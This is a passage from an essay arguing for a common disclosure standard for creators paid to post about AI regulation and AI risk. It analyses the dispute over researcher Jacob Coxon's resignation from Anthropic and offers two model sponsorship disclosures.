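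A fellowship that ended months ago is a harder case, because a permanent duty to disclose would follow people through their careers. *Lessons from NAD on Influencer Marketing and Consumer Trust*, from the advertising self-regulator BBB National Programs, cites a similar case in which a creator had received free products from a brand but had no current formal relationship with it. It says that creators must disclose any connection their audience would not expect. A book reviewer who finished an AI safety fellowship in spring and posts about extinction in August could say, "I got into this on a paid fellowship last spring." A sensible default is to repeat the disclosure in posts on the subject for a year. After that, a line on her profile is enough, unless she hopes to get more money from the same people.

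Some creators already held the view they are paid to express, and they may find a label insulting. Linzer and colleagues are right that payment and conviction often go together, but money can still affect how often a creator raises a subject, when she posts, and whether she mentions evidence against her view. Someone who has opposed state AI laws for years could say, "I've argued this since 2023, and an industry group is now paying me to make more videos about it." Anyone can check the older videos, so this creator can offer better proof of sincerity than most.

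Free travel and access often come without payment. An AI company might fly a creator to see a data centre, or give her a new model a week before her rivals get it. Newspapers have travel budgets and can refuse the flight, but a creator who works alone may have no other way to see the data centre. She should take the trip if it is worth taking and tell viewers who paid for it. She should also disclose early access, because the company can withdraw it after a hostile video.

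If the sponsor keeps its donors secret, the creator can't disclose them, but she can ask who they are. If the sponsor refuses to answer, she can tell her audience that "this group does not publish its donors", which is useful to them and gives the sponsor a reason to reconsider. A creator who accepts an offer from an agency that won't name its client is lending her reputation to a stranger. Sabine Hossenfelder, who reported receiving such an offer, was right to turn it down.

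An employee of an advocacy group may never receive a fee for a post, but the salary is usually worth far more. A ControlAI staff member who posts about superintelligence from a personal account should mention the job in the post, because people scrolling through a feed will not see the profile. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company and posts against regulation should likewise disclose the shares in the post. Adding "opinions my own" addresses whether the employer controls the post but does not identify the employer.

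### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. In an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) writes that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and said that neither was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reports that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. X counted more than 100 million views of Coxon's announcement within about a day.

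Accusations followed quickly. Huxiu reports that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, replied to a sceptical post with "Seems like a setup". Musk later called the affair a "psyop", arguing that a post from a new account with almost no history should not have spread so far. Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, saw signs of manipulation in the wording of the post and the speed of the news coverage. Neither produced evidence that anyone had paid for it.

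According to Huxiu, which cites a CNN interview, Coxon and several friends worked on the wording of his post in a shared document, and he had lined up people to repost it first. He said he had not expected it to spread so widely. Editing a draft does not make his friends sponsors, and most people would ask for a second opinion before publicly accusing their employer of endangering the world.

The one documented fact about Coxon's finances counts in his favour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This counters the suspicion that he was exaggerating the company's power to promote it, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, was supporting him.

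On 24 September the website Pirate Wires published a report with a more specific allegation. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the report's summary on a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The report cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

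If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading, and the advance booking for Soares would show that the firm knew what was coming. But the summary does not identify who paid DEY or report that anyone paid Coxon. Publicity is worth money, so someone who accepts publicity from a firm with a stake in the debate should disclose the arrangement. If the firm was arranging Coxon's interviews, it would have been enough to say, "The firm arranging my interviews also represents several AI safety groups," and Pirate Wires would have had much less to reveal.

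In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere. But he argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement, effective altruism, before joining either company, and chose his timing with its support. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and have funded much of the work on AI risk. Goertzel's account is consistent with everything Coxon has admitted, but long-held beliefs and well-connected friends are not evidence of payment.

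The newsletter Obsolete rejects the whole theory, arguing that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day and that the AI industry would have a better image if one could. That is a good reason to doubt that money explains the post's reach. It doesn't rule out a planned launch, because a post that organisers prepared can still spread further than they could have paid for.

Coxon's defenders made a similar charge against his critics. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many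 of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome amplified the backlash, but not that anyone paid them for their posts or that one organiser directed them. One would expect a sudden rise in attacks after any post that so many people saw. Johnston looked for accounts promoting the narrative, so the sample can't show what share of the criticism came from the industry. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think fears about AI are hype.

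Johnston, whose organisation has received money from the safety movement's donors, acknowledges that safety groups are well funded too, and concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". The published evidence broadly supports him. Each side can show that its opponents had organised allies, but neither has shown that anyone paid Coxon or the people who attacked him. Such a payment also wouldn't show whether AI companies are taking reckless risks, the question Coxon had raised.

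### Why both sides should follow one standard

Some safety advocates would say the two sides are not alike, because an investor in AI companies stands to make money from weak rules, while a philanthropist who fears extinction may gain nothing from strict ones. This difference matters, and viewers can take it into account only if both sponsors are named. Exempting people with good motives would require someone to judge motives, and each side is sure that its own are good. Industry groups say they are protecting jobs and keeping America ahead of China, and many of their supporters believe it.

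A common standard would also make accusations easier to assess. A critic can now call any unlabelled post paid with little risk of being proved wrong. If sponsors on both sides routinely insisted on disclosure, critics would need evidence for that charge. Groups that demand openness from their opponents would also find it harder to excuse themselves. A safety group can't credibly complain that creators paid by Build American AI didn't name it while paying for videos that give viewers no information about the safety group's own donors.

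Disclosure can burden small creators, who can't afford lawyers and may earn $100 for a video, if they must investigate a sponsor's finances or interpret several sets of rules. The burden mostly disappears if the sponsor has to supply an accurate disclosure sentence and pay for the time it takes to read it out. The sponsor knows its donors and has the contract, and it can write one disclosure for a hundred creators. Creators should still be free to add to the sentence, because they may know things the sponsor doesn't, such as whether an agency rewrote the video's ending.

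Harassment is a more serious worry. Other creators attacked participants in Chorus once their names came out, and a donor to an unpopular cause may have good reason to fear losing their job. But creators already appear in their videos, and much of the criticism of Chorus was about its secrecy. Donors deserve more protection because they have not put themselves in public view. A disclosure could protect smaller donors by naming only those who provide, say, a tenth or more of the sponsor's budget and describing the rest in general terms. In rare cases a large donor may face a real threat of violence, and then the creator can say that the main donor is anonymous, so viewers at least know that a name is being withheld.

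Both sides should be most troubled by the objection that people will use a disclosure as an excuse to ignore a true claim. A warning about AI can be true even if a worried billionaire paid for it, and fifty sets of state rules may well be a nuisance to small businesses even if investors are the ones pointing it out. Much of the argument about Coxon was over who had booked the interviews instead of whether he was right.

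A funded creator can give viewers something to check by linking to the evidence, as Kurzgesagt does, and including the best argument on the other side. This is better than hiding the payment, because a claim becomes even easier to dismiss when the payment comes out later. The chatbot experiment also suggests that people still consider arguments after a disclosure. Knowing about the sponsor is most useful for deciding how hard to look for what the video left out.

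### Two model disclosures

The invented bakery post labelled only "#ad" needs two more pieces of information about the sponsor and one about the script. A full version could read:

> This is a paid ad for Neighbors for Clear Rules, a lobbying group funded mostly by investors in AI companies. Its agency wrote the line about fifty states and approved this video.

That disclosure is 29 words and takes about 12 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, which is long for a one-minute video. The creator could say "This is a paid ad for Neighbors for Clear Rules, which AI investors fund" in about six seconds and show the rest as large text on the screen. She should do both at the start.

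The sponsor will probably object most to the second sentence. Followers who hear that an agency wrote the line about fifty states may wonder whether the creator's brother ever complained about it. She can say so if he did, but if he didn't, the line should not be in the video, even with a disclosure.

For the other side, suppose that the equally imaginary Slow Lane Foundation pays a science presenter to make a 20-minute video about the danger of superintelligent AI. The presenter could open with this:

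> The Slow Lane Foundation paid for this whole video, and most of its money comes from Ruth Alder, a software founder who wants superintelligent AI banned. The foundation proposed the topic and checked my draft for errors, but I decided what went in.

The words "this whole video" make clear that the foundation paid for more than a segment. The disclosure states what Alder wants because few viewers would know her name. The last sentence credits the presenter with independence without hiding that the foundation chose the subject. The disclosure takes about 17 seconds to read aloud, less than 2% of the running time.

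If Alder's foundation had cut a passage about the benefits of AI, the statement "checked my draft for errors" would be false, and the presenter would have to say that the foundation had asked for cuts. If Neighbors for Clear Rules refused to identify its funders, the bakery post should describe the group as "a lobbying group that does not publish its donors". The creator should settle these points before signing, because a contract that forbids her to describe the sponsor's role also prevents an honest disclosure.
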